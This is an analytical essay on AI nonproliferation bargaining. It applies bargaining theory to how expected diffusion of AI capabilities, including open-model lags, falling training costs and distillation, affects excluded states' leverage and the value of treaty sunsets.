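# Expected diffusion as an outside option in AI nonproliferation bargaining

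## What is an AI nonproliferation bargain, and what is claimed about diffusion?

An AI nonproliferation bargain is an agreement in which states that already have a dangerous AI capability give other states something in exchange for forgoing it. Researchers have drafted several, but no government has signed one. Most of the drafts are modeled on nuclear diplomacy, and most concern very capable systems, such as those that could automate AI research, break into critical infrastructure, or help someone build a biological weapon. The leading states might offer advanced chips, supervised use of their own systems, money, or a promise that the restrictions will eventually end.

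The spread of AI capabilities complicates all these proposals. A government that expects to have a capability in two years, regardless of what it signs, will weigh an offer differently from one that expects never to have it. This difference is the basis for an argument about which side has the stronger bargaining position and how much a promised end date is worth.

An incumbent is a state that already has the capability and wants others to forgo it. An excluded state lacks the capability and is asked to accept restraint. The United States is the clearest incumbent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes American models to be about seven months ahead of China's. The United States and its allies also control the hardware. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts only one to three companies at many steps of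 the supply chain for AI chips, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as likely excluded states, which import many advanced chips and could resent limits. China does not fit neatly into either group. Its laboratories have capabilities that most states lack, but American export controls have kept the best chips from it since October 2022. A state can therefore be an incumbent for one capability and an excluded state for the next.

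### What restraint would mean

*The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes such a bargain in detail. It builds on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. States would ban any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, which is the amount of calculation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). To enforce the ban, they would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, check through the hardware that nobody uses the chips for forbidden training, and track new chips from the factory to make sure they go only to those data centres. They would also restrict research that reduces the compute that training needs, because it lets developers train a dangerous model without crossing the threshold.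 Rival states would be allowed to verify all of this.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and finds thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. By Belfield's figure, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Even the highest threshold is therefore below the compute used for a model that is now several generations old, and the lowest is 20,000 times below it. The proposals also differ on what should happen above the threshold. Some would require audits and oversight, some would reserve such training for a joint international laboratory, and some would forbid it.

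Limits on training are not enough if states can obtain the capability by receiving models trained elsewhere. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised processors to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, and once a model exists, no state can easily prove to another that it has deleted every copy. An excluded state therefore has to agree to refuse transfers as well as not to train models, and the incumbents have to keep their own models from leaking.

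Some writers on AI nonproliferation do not have a bargain in mind. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use "nonproliferation" to mean keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists and small pariah states, and they rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain major rivals. Incumbents would negotiate terms only with governments whose consent they need, not with terrorist groups.

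### What the excluded state wants in return

An excluded state that signs gives up the economic growth and military strength that the capability might bring, and it may come to depend on foreign systems that it cannot influence. Even without compensation, it benefits from a world in which fewer states build dangerous systems. Whether that is enough to persuade it to sign depends on how seriously its government takes the danger. Many will also object to the inequality itself. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found among them the objection that a club of advanced states may deepen the division between those that have a technology and those that do not. Belfield concedes that critics could accuse his own plan of creating an "unfair divide".

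The usual model for an AI nonproliferation bargain is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspection of their civil nuclear programmes. In return, they received a claim to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. The disarmament promise remains contentious. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended without consensus, as the previous two had, partly because the nuclear powers resisted serious talk of disarmament.

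An inducement is a benefit that incumbents offer in return for restraint. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis sort the possible benefits into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the profits. They note that leading states could make any of these conditional on joining common safety standards. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of top-end AI chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant with its safety rules. He thinks this inducement would work for years because chips go out of date too quickly for stockpiles to stay useful. But Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might hoard chips beforehand to keep some unmonitored capability. Both could be right, since old chips would be little use for competing at the frontier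 but might still train or run a dangerous model.

The reservation price is the least an excluded state would accept in return for restraint. If offered less, the state does better by staying out of the bargain. In this argument, diffusion affects the bargain through the reservation price.

### How diffusion changes the price

Diffusion is the spread of a capability to states that did not develop it first, through published methods, released models, copying or falling costs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how falling costs spread capabilities. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As the money needed for a given level of performance falls, more actors can reach it. They call this the access effect. The same improvements also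 let a rich developer get more for its existing budget, which they call the performance effect, so the leader can remain ahead while those behind it improve.

A treaty that names a particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, is mostly vulnerable to the access effect, even if the leader has since developed something better. The leader's progress matters more to a state worried about its standing against a rival, since last year's capability may not make up for being a year behind.

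The diffusion date, D, is when an excluded state would get the capability if it signed nothing. It depends partly on what the incumbents do. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances by its own research and also closes a little under 11% of its remaining gap to the leader each month by diffusion. In the worked example, the follower begins six months behind and draws 81% of its early progress from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows. Gan took the six and twelve months from a published scenario and fitted the model to them, so they are not evidence about how fast real states catch up. The mechanism is still a reason not to treat D as a fixed date that an excluded state can simply wait for.

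A simple example shows how D affects the reservation price. Suppose a treaty asks for ten years of restraint. A state that expects the capability in two years would give up eight years of use. If each year is worth $1 billion to it, it will want about $8 billion, or the equivalent in chips and access. A state that expects the capability in twelve years gives up nothing it would have had, and could sign for almost nothing. This calculation leaves out, among other things, the safety the treaty brings, any punishment for staying out, and the state's doubts about its own forecast. But it shows that a state will want more in return for restraint if it expects diffusion sooner.

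### Two kinds of sunset

A sunset, S, is a promised date or condition on which a restriction ends. Writers on AI agreements apply the idea to two different promises.

A promise by incumbents to stop withholding something may be called a denial sunset. Belfield's chip agreement contains one that depends on a condition instead of a date. A state that has not met the safety rules cannot buy large numbers of the best chips, but this "does not have to be permanent", and the members can reassess once the state complies.

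The other is a restraint sunset, a promise that the excluded state's own duty to forgo the capability will end. Finke, for example, proposes a fixed period for a cap on training compute, after which an organisation that the parties set up at the start would specify the conditions under which development could safely go ahead. His proposal includes a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The cap binds the leading states too, so his agreement is broader than a pure nonproliferation bargain, but the sunset works the same way for a state that lacks the capability. He found little precedent to draw on, since none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, sets out criteria for ending the treaty as a whole.

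Diffusion affects the two promises in opposite ways. Suppose again that a state expects to have the capability in two years. If incumbents promise to lift their chip controls in year ten, they are offering something the state expects to have had for eight years by then, at least where the chips matter only as a means to that capability. The promise is worth little to the state, and by year ten the controls are worth little to the incumbents. A release in year ten from the state's own promise not to build becomes more important to the state when diffusion is early, because without it the state would remain bound long after the capability had come within reach. Incumbents also give up more by granting the release, because a state that could build the system may then do so lawfully. A treaty can contain both promises, and even set the same date for both, so they are easy to confuse.

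### The three claims

The argument about diffusion consists of three claims, and each could be true without the others.

The leverage claim is that expected diffusion gives excluded states bargaining power. A state that will get the capability anyway loses less when talks fail, so it can hold out for more. In bargaining theory, diffusion improves the state's outside option, which is what a bargainer gets by leaving the talks for good. The next section examines whether this description is right, since the capability also spreads while talks continue, and the section after that examines how soon excluded states can actually expect to have it. Incumbents have a reason to offer benefits in exchange for restraint only because the capability would otherwise spread, since they would not need an agreement if they could deny it to everyone forever.

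The refusal claim is that this leverage will lead some excluded states to reject restraint altogether. That inference is the claim's weak point, because a bargainer in a strong position usually gets better terms and still signs. Refusal needs another cause, such as demands that no incumbent will meet or a promise that nobody believes. The section on refusal discusses these causes. The histories of nuclear bargaining and of trade in medicines, computers and AI chips give evidence on both leverage and refusal, because the side under pressure in those cases could also sometimes expect to get what it wanted from another source.

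The cheap-sunset claim is that incumbents give up little by promising sunsets and that these promises are weak inducements, both because diffusion will already have delivered the promised thing by the sunset date. The ten-year example suggests that this fits denial sunsets far better than restraint sunsets. The section on sunsets tests the claim by comparing S with D, and the section on draft AI agreements examines which actual offers keep their value.

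No single work seems to make all three claims, though the literature contains parts of each. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may determine when and to whom a capability becomes available, but not whether it does. Clare and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may prove redundant if markets spread the benefits anyway, which is close to the cheap-sunset claim but concerns benefits in general. Gan comes closest to a formal model. It includes diffusion from leader to follower and a voluntary decision to join a pause, but the parties are two rivals and neither pays the other to sign. Finke thinks an outsider catching up would be a likely reason for a signatory to withdraw. He recommends a four-month notice period, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

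Some of the literature points the other way. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a lagging state might press for guarantees early, while it still has military and economic leverage. On that view, time weakens the state that is behind. Article XV, the withdrawal clause in the model treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, would make being outside the agreement less attractive, since a state that leaves remains subject to "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

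A more basic objection is that the leading incumbent may not want to bargain. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that arms control, which counts and caps weapons, does not suit a general-purpose technology in which states compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. It cites the Trump administration's 2025 withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era rule on chip exports, two days before it was due to take effect. The Commerce Department's stated reason was that the rule would have stifled American innovation.

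## Is expected diffusion an outside option in the sense of bargaining theory?

The leverage claim treats diffusion as an outside option, which is accurate only if an excluded state has to leave the talks to benefit from it. If the state benefits while the talks continue, diffusion is what bargaining theorists call an inside option. Diffusion that is twenty years away can still help an excluded state if it is an inside option, whereas an outside option helps only when diffusion is fairly close.

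### How two sides divide a gain

Suppose two sides can create something worth 100 by agreeing, and get nothing until they agree how to divide it. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that needs only two inputs, the deals open to the two sides and what each side gets if there is no deal, which is its disagreement payoff. His solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

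(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u is what a side gets from the deal and d is its disagreement payoff. If both sides care only about how much of the 100 they get, each receives its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains. If both disagreement payoffs are zero, each side gets 50.

Nash derived this rule from general principles without modelling the haggling, so "no deal" could mean either the situation while the two sides are still negotiating or the situation after one of them has walked out. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, settle the question by modelling the haggling with a game that Rubinstein published in 1982.

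In Rubinstein's bargaining game, the sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal to both, say by a tenth. A side that refuses an offer makes the next one, so an offer has to match what the other side could get by refusing. If the proposer gets x, the responder must get 0.9x. Since the shares add up to 100, the proposer gets about 52.6 and the responder about 47.4. Rubinstein showed that, under fairly general conditions, this is the only outcome in which neither side relies on a threat it would not carry out. The sides settle at once because both can see where further bargaining would lead. As rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the shares approach 50 each, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

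The more patient side gets a larger share. If one side discounts the future at 10% a year and the other at 5%, the second gets two-thirds. Muthoo (2000) suggests in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* that this is why poor countries, which are usually keener to settle, tend to get less in trade negotiations. An excluded state that badly needs chips now would have the same problem.

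### An alternative that requires leaving

If two equally patient sides are dividing 100, and one has an outside option worth 30 while the other has nothing, the split stays at 50/50. The other side knows that a bargainer who can have 50 by staying will not leave for 30. Putting 30 into Nash's formula as the disagreement payoff would wrongly give that bargainer 65, which is 30 plus half of the remaining 70. If the outside option is worth 60, the threat to leave is credible. The other side has to match the 60 but has no reason to offer more, so the split is 60/40.

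Under the outside option principle, an alternative that requires leaving changes the deal only if it is better than what the bargainer would get by staying, and then the bargainer gets exactly the value of the alternative. If both sides have alternatives that are better than their shares, there is no deal. In Muthoo's example, a seller values a house at £50,000 and a buyer values it at £70,000, and they would settle at £60,000. A rival buyer's firm offer of £59,000 would leave the price at £60,000, while an offer of £61,000 would raise it to £61,000.

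Using an outside option as a disagreement payoff is a common mistake, and the resulting error can be large. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, reworks a case in which a mining company owes a farmer the return of his topsoil. The work would cost the company $30,000 and is worth $8,000 to the farmer, so both can gain if he accepts a payment instead. Splitting the difference gives a payment of $19,000. But returning the soil would end the bargaining, so the farmer's right to insist on it is an outside option. On Wickelgren's analysis, the company need offer no more than $8,000.

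The outside option principle assumes that a bargainer can leave after refusing an offer, but not immediately after the other side has refused one of its own. If it could leave then, it could present each offer as its last, and Binmore and colleagues report that the game would have several possible outcomes, in some of which the threat to leave works. Wickelgren argues that in lawsuits there is nearly always time for one more offer. The same seems true of diplomacy, since governments can be contacted again after they break off talks.

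The other assumption is that neither side can bind itself to a final demand. If both could, and their demands clashed, each would be left with its alternative, which would then count as a disagreement payoff. A side with an outside option of 30 would then get 65. Thomas Schelling, who made such commitments famous, doubted how often anyone can make them, and Binmore and colleagues share his doubts. A government that has promised its parliament a certain minimum may come close to making one.

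### An alternative that pays during the talks

Muthoo's seller also lives in the house while she bargains, and the benefit she gets from living there is her inside option. Muthoo (1999), in *Inside Options*, measures it as a flow. If she gets a benefit of g a year from the house and discounts the future at rate r, keeping it forever is worth g/r to her. With a benefit of 1.5 a year and a discount rate of 5%, that is 30.

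This 30 does go into Nash's formula. The seller loses less than the buyer from each month of disagreement, because she has the house in the meantime, so she can hold out for more without threatening anything. She gets 30 plus half of the remaining 70, which makes the split 65/35.

Wickelgren's example of the same effect is a coal supplier bound to make monthly deliveries that each cost it 10 more than the contract price and are worth 2 to the buyer. The deliveries continue while the two discuss ending the contract. At the discount rate he assumes, the remaining deliveries would cost the supplier 100 and benefit the buyer by 20, so the supplier pays 60, halfway between the two, to end the contract. Similarly, Binmore and colleagues say that wage bargaining should be modeled with the payoffs that the firm and the workers receive during a strike, which is why a union builds up a strike fund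 and a firm builds up stocks. Barnett's worry that governments might hoard chips before a ban is another example, because hoarded chips would let a state do without a deal for longer.

The other side's inside option matters as much as a side's own. When two equally patient sides divide 100, each gets 50 plus half the difference between its own inside option and the other's. If the seller's is 30 and the buyer's is 20, the seller gets 55, compared with 65 if the buyer's were zero.

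### Do people bargain this way?

The best-known test, *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989), compared the outside option principle with the conventional method, which treats an outside option as a disagreement payoff. The principle was much better at predicting the deals made by London School of Economics students who had never studied bargaining theory. Wickelgren adds that a taste for fairness does not justify the conventional method, since the principle usually gives the more equal split. That also makes the evidence for the principle a little weaker, because when an option is worth less than half the total, people who like equal shares and people who recognize an empty threat will both settle at 50/50.

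Later experiments fit the theory less well. Zwick and Mak's *Gaming with Fairness* describes a 1994 experiment by Weg and Zwick in which pairs divided $20, and every refusal cost one player $2.00 and the other $0.10. In theory, the player with the low costs should get nearly everything. Some pairs could also quit, which left both players with nothing except the costs they had already run up. Quitting is a worthless outside option, so it should have changed nothing. But by the third game, when the low-cost player made the first offer, that player got at least 80% of the money in 59% of the games without a quit move and in none of the games with one. Players quit in only 4 of 108 games.

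Differences in patience predicted offers no better in a 1990 study that Zwick and Mak describe. In theory, the player who moved first should have received 91%, 60% or 18% of the total, depending on which player's money lost value faster. The average final offers came out in the opposite order, and a simple rule of equal payoffs fitted them well. Zwick and Mak think people accept an unequal deal when the weaker player can do nothing about the inequality. In the 1990 study, the weaker player could keep refusing until the money had shrunk to almost nothing for both, and in the 1994 study, quitting had a similar effect.

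Experiments have also tested how disagreement payoffs affect bargaining. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had subjects earn their disagreement payoffs. About a quarter of the time, one side's disagreement payoff was more than half the total, so that side would lose by agreeing to an equal split. Subjects still responded to their bargaining position less than theory predicts. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, tested the assumption about who can walk out and when. There the predictions did hold up, once he allowed for people's dislike of unequal outcomes.

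The subjects were mostly students playing for small sums, and a foreign ministry has more time to work out its position. But if governments behave at all like these subjects, weak outside options will have some effect, and inside options will have less effect than the formula implies. The difference between 50 and 65 is probably too large, but there is no good reason to think it is zero.

### Where diffusion belongs

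Expected diffusion is an inside option by Wickelgren's test, which is whether a bargainer can take the benefit and still have a deal left to make. Diffusion continues during talks, so an excluded state gets the benefit without leaving them. If the state has the capability by the fifth year of talks, it can still offer to stop using it or not to acquire the next one.

Diffusion comes whether or not a state chooses it, so it is not an outside option even if it ends the talks. It may end them because deleting a model is so hard to prove that a state that already has the capability may have no credible restraint left to offer. The farmer's talks also ended once he had his soil back, but he had to choose to insist on the work, and he would not have done so if the company had offered him enough.

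That makes it resemble a third case in the theory, an outside event that ends the talks. Muthoo supposes that the housing market might pick up while the seller is haggling. She would then sell to someone else at a profit of £3,000, and the buyer would find another house and gain £7,000. Neither will accept a deal worth less than that, so the price has to fall between £53,000 and £63,000. If she expected a profit of £8,000 instead, her lowest acceptable price would rise to £58,000. She gets a better deal when she would be better off after the talks collapse, even though she never threatens to end them.

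Binmore and colleagues show how to calculate a side's disagreement payoff when it expects an event such as diffusion. If the event arrives at rate λ a year and leaves the side with b, the payoff is λb/(λ + r), where r is the discount rate. Suppose an excluded state has a 10% chance each year of getting a capability worth 60 to it, and discounts at 5%. Its disagreement payoff is 40, and it gets 70 out of 100. Diffusion gives the state this leverage whether or not it leaves the talks.

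A capability is an outside option if a state could get it only by means that would end the talks, such as stealing a model's weights or openly starting a crash programme. A better offer from a rival incumbent is also an outside option if accepting it means joining the rival's camp.

The table compares the two readings for a state that knows its diffusion date. It assumes that the capability is worth 60 to the state from the day it arrives, that both sides discount at 5% a year, that a deal is worth 100 whenever they sign it, and that the incumbents get nothing in the meantime. The state's share is everything it gains from the deal, including what the incumbents pay and any added safety.

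| Diffusion date | Value today of waiting for it | State's share if diffusion is an inside option | State's share if diffusion is an outside option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54 | 77 | 54 |
| 5 years | 47 | 74 | 50 |
| 10 years | 37 | 68 | 50 |
| 20 years | 23 | 61 | 50 |
| Never | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If diffusion is an outside option, it helps the state only when it is less than about four years away. Otherwise the state gets the same share as one that never expects to have the capability. If diffusion is an inside option, even a twenty-year wait raises the state's share from 50 to 61. The claim that expected diffusion gives the state leverage therefore does not depend on diffusion being fast, although the amount of leverage does.

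An incumbent government that enjoys its lead while talks drag on has an inside option of its own, which lowers the state's share. Diffusion erodes that lead, and it may also leave the incumbents worse off, because dangerous systems reach more hands. Suppose the state's disagreement payoff is 30 and both sides are equally patient. The state gets 55 if the incumbents gain 20 from delay, 65 if they neither gain nor lose, and 70 if they lose 10. In the middle case, a state that discounts twice as fast as the incumbents gets about 53 instead of 65, provided its inside option is still worth 30 to it. Diffusion still helps that state a good deal, since without the inside option it would get only about 33.

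The analysis so far covers two sides, but an AI agreement would have many. Binmore and colleagues give an example with three bargainers in which any division can be an equilibrium if the bargainers are patient enough. *Bargaining with Outside Options* (Binmore and Eguia, 2017) reviews theories of bargaining in larger groups, including legislatures that decide by majority. The two-sided calculations are most useful when excluded states negotiate as a bloc or an incumbent deals with them one at a time.

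### What a standstill would change

A standstill is a promise not to pursue the capability while talks continue. If an excluded state keeps a standstill, it can benefit from diffusion only by leaving the talks, so its inside option becomes an outside option. If diffusion is ten years away, the state's share in the table falls from 68 to 50.

That is the result if the state's progress simply stops during the standstill, so that it is still ten years from the capability whenever it leaves. In practice the rest of the world would keep publishing and releasing models. After ten years the state could leave and have the capability almost at once, and from then on the incumbents would have to give it 60. The extra 10, discounted over ten years, is worth about 6 today, so if both sides anticipate this, the state would get about 56 at the start. A standstill would still remove most of its advantage.

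During a standstill, a government can stop its own training runs fairly easily, but it may struggle to stop its companies and universities from downloading open models and running them on a few processors. Whatever they gain this way remains an inside option, so incumbents that want a standstill to work would have to ask for controls on using models as well as on training them.

An excluded state should also be reluctant to agree to a standstill, since on these figures it would lose between 12 and 18 points. It could reasonably ask for chips or access worth that much before the main talks begin. The risk is that it sees the standstill as a harmless gesture of good faith and asks for nothing in return. Incumbents can also weaken the state's position more crudely, by tightening export controls during the talks. That delays diffusion, but the state can still benefit from it without leaving the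 talks.

Joining an agreement has much the same effect as a standstill. A member that has given up a capability can get it back only by withdrawing, so diffusion is an outside option for it in any later dispute. This matters for terms the parties leave until after signing, such as the conditions for ending the cap in Finke's proposal. An excluded state would have more influence over those conditions before it signed than in the years just after. Its leverage would return once withdrawal offered more than staying in, which might take years.

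## How soon can an excluded state expect the capability to reach it?

In the last section's example, a state that benefits from diffusion during the talks gets 61 out of 100 if the capability is twenty years away and 77 if it is two years away. Most published estimates of how far followers trail the leaders are shorter, between four and ten months. But they describe conditions where the leading laboratories keep improving their models and sell access to almost anyone, and an agreement could change both conditions. The estimates are therefore a better guide to a state's position during the talks than to its prospects if other states sign without it.

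### How far behind the followers are

For most excluded states, the quickest way to get a capability is to download an open-weight model, which anyone with enough processors can run because its developer publishes the weights. Closed models stay on their developers' servers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured how far open models trail closed ones using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better than that day's best open model. On average, that date was four months earlier. In a previous analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found a lag of three months.

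This is a lenient test of catching up. Epoch AI re-estimates the index many times from resampled scores and counts an open model as level with an older leader if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the re-estimates. If the open model had to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but the margins of error overlap, so the test can treat the two as equal.

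Even six months may be too short. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would raise Epoch AI's four-month estimate to seven or eight months. But private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose bugs can make the models look worse than they are.

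The gap between countries is similar. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months, according to Epoch AI. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the difference in score between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7%, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. But an excluded state needs to know how long it will wait, and a small difference in score can still take months to close.

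A treaty would probably name dangerous capabilities, which general scores don't measure well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured one of them, hacking. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how models did on 70 tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could manage to others that take a specialist with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran models through a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives this second result less weight because it rests on fewer tests. It adds that a stalled run does not show whether the model lacked hacking skill or could not keep up a long plan.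 Through most of 2025, AISI's internal tests had shown open models lagging by six to ten months.

These results do not cover the largest recent advances. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its results cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat them. AISI's tests give little support to the suggestion, in The American Conservative's opinion piece *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, that a Chinese model released in June might match Mythos. In those tests, the strongest open model at the time matched a closed model from February. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on writing exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser. It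 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels. An excluded state had therefore waited four months for the hacking ability of February's best model and was still waiting for that of April's best.

All these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. A state deciding whether to sign needs to know the second, which is a forecast and depends on what happens to chips, talent and research. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate. The average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other. Open models improving at that pace would need about twice as long to reach today's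 best as the headline figure of four months suggests.

An excluded state may wait longer still for a model that is useful in practice. DeepSeek's R1, an open Chinese model, seemed close to the leading American models in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, released in the summer of 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that made the American companies rich. A finance ministry interested in growth would probably put D later than benchmark results suggest.

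### How fast the cost falls

A state that cannot download a capability can try to reproduce it. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year because developers find more efficient ways to train models.

Suppose reproducing a capability costs $1 billion today, and an excluded state will pay for it once the cost falls to $10 million. Both figures are illustrative. The table assumes that cost falls in proportion to compute, and also shows how long incumbents could delay the state with a control that triples its costs.

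| Yearly fall in cost | Time for $1 billion to become $10 million | Delay from tripling the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 12 months |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 7 months |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 3 months |

The gap between 1.1 and 4.2 years is larger than the whole range of measured lags. Older examples suggest a rate near the slow end. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), and two years later the company Mosaic claimed that it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. This would mean that the cost fell by a factor of a little over 3 a year. The cost of the ImageNet test, described in the first section, fell by a factor of almost 4 a year. Both declines include cheaper hardware as well as better methods, and Mosaic's claim about its own prices deserves some caution. Both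 cases also predate the current generation of models, so they do not rule out faster rates now.

In at least one case, the cost of running a capability has fallen faster than the cost of reproducing it. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost $85 with Anthropic's closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which lagged them by months and did somewhat worse. An excluded state can't benefit from low running costs until somebody releases the weights, but after that almost any government could afford the capability.

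### Copying by distillation

The United States has far more AI chips than China, but Chinese models lag by less than that difference would suggest. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from late 2026, puts the gap at six and a half months and says researchers would expect about thirteen months from compute alone. It attributes most of the difference to distillation.

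To distil a model, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records its answers and any accompanying reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Developers can do this at several stages of training, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. In another version, the stronger model grades the weaker one's answers and the developer trains on the grades. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes how DeepSeek used Anthropic's Claude in this way. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. When it banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

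80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap, as much as quadrupling the number of chips would. That figure should be treated as a guess because, as Just Security points out, outsiders can hardly measure how much a given distillation campaign improves a model. The thirteen-month figure relies on a comparison of chips that is also uncertain. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at 16 times China's, while a Federal Reserve analysis quoted by Just Security puts the American share of the world's high-end capacity at 74% and the Chinese share at 14%, or about five to one. Anthropic also attributes the narrow gap to distillation and to loopholes in export controls, but it competes with the Chinese laboratories and has an interest in that explanation.

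The leaders could make copying harder, but they may not be able to stop it while they sell access. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to copy. Limits on customers also have gaps. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies that the Pentagon lists as having likely military ties. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, then lifted the restrictions by July 1.

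Few excluded states could use distillation themselves, since it still takes a capable laboratory and a good supply of chips. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Matan Chorev of the research organisation RAND argues that no emerging power has the combination of chips, capital, talent and energy that frontier AI requires, and that their distance from the great powers will grow. These states instead get their capabilities from Chinese companies that build models, partly by copying American ones, and then publish the weights. How soon they get a capability therefore depends on whether a few Chinese companies keep publishing and whether Beijing lets them. The American Conservative cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models. If it imposes them, Brazil or Kenya could wait years instead of a few months,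 even if the gap between China and the United States stays the same.

### When a regime of denial breaks down

Falling costs alone do not show that incumbents will lose control, since a regime can cope with some unwanted demand. Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (RAND, 2026) offers a way to think about when it no longer can, by considering actors that each compare the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it.

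Once someone has demonstrated the capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware improves, methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring. The regime will let only some of them have it, so the number it must stop grows even if its rules never change. Stopping them takes money and attention, and the burden may eventually exceed what the regime can sustain.

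Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten actors value the capability at more than $1 billion, forty at more than $100 million and two hundred at more than $10 million. The incumbents accept the first ten and can monitor a hundred others. While the capability costs $1 billion, they have nobody to stop. If the cost falls by a factor of three each year, it reaches $100 million after about two years, and they have to stop thirty actors. After 4.2 years it reaches $10 million, and they have to stop 190, which is more than they can monitor. A control that tripled the cost would delay each of these dates by a year. Cheaper monitoring that doubled the number they could watch would let them monitor all 190 and continue past 4.2 years.

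According to Sytsma, a regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. The conditions are plausibly that the cost of the capability keeps falling, demand outgrows the access the regime tolerates, and enforcement becomes too expensive to sustain. On that reading, governments have the least control over the falling cost, but they can tolerate more access and choose enforcement methods whose cost rises slowly with the number of actors. Sytsma recommends investing in such methods and building defences in the meantime. He would focus on the other things an attacker needs to cause harm with the capability, since these may stay scarce after the models have spread.

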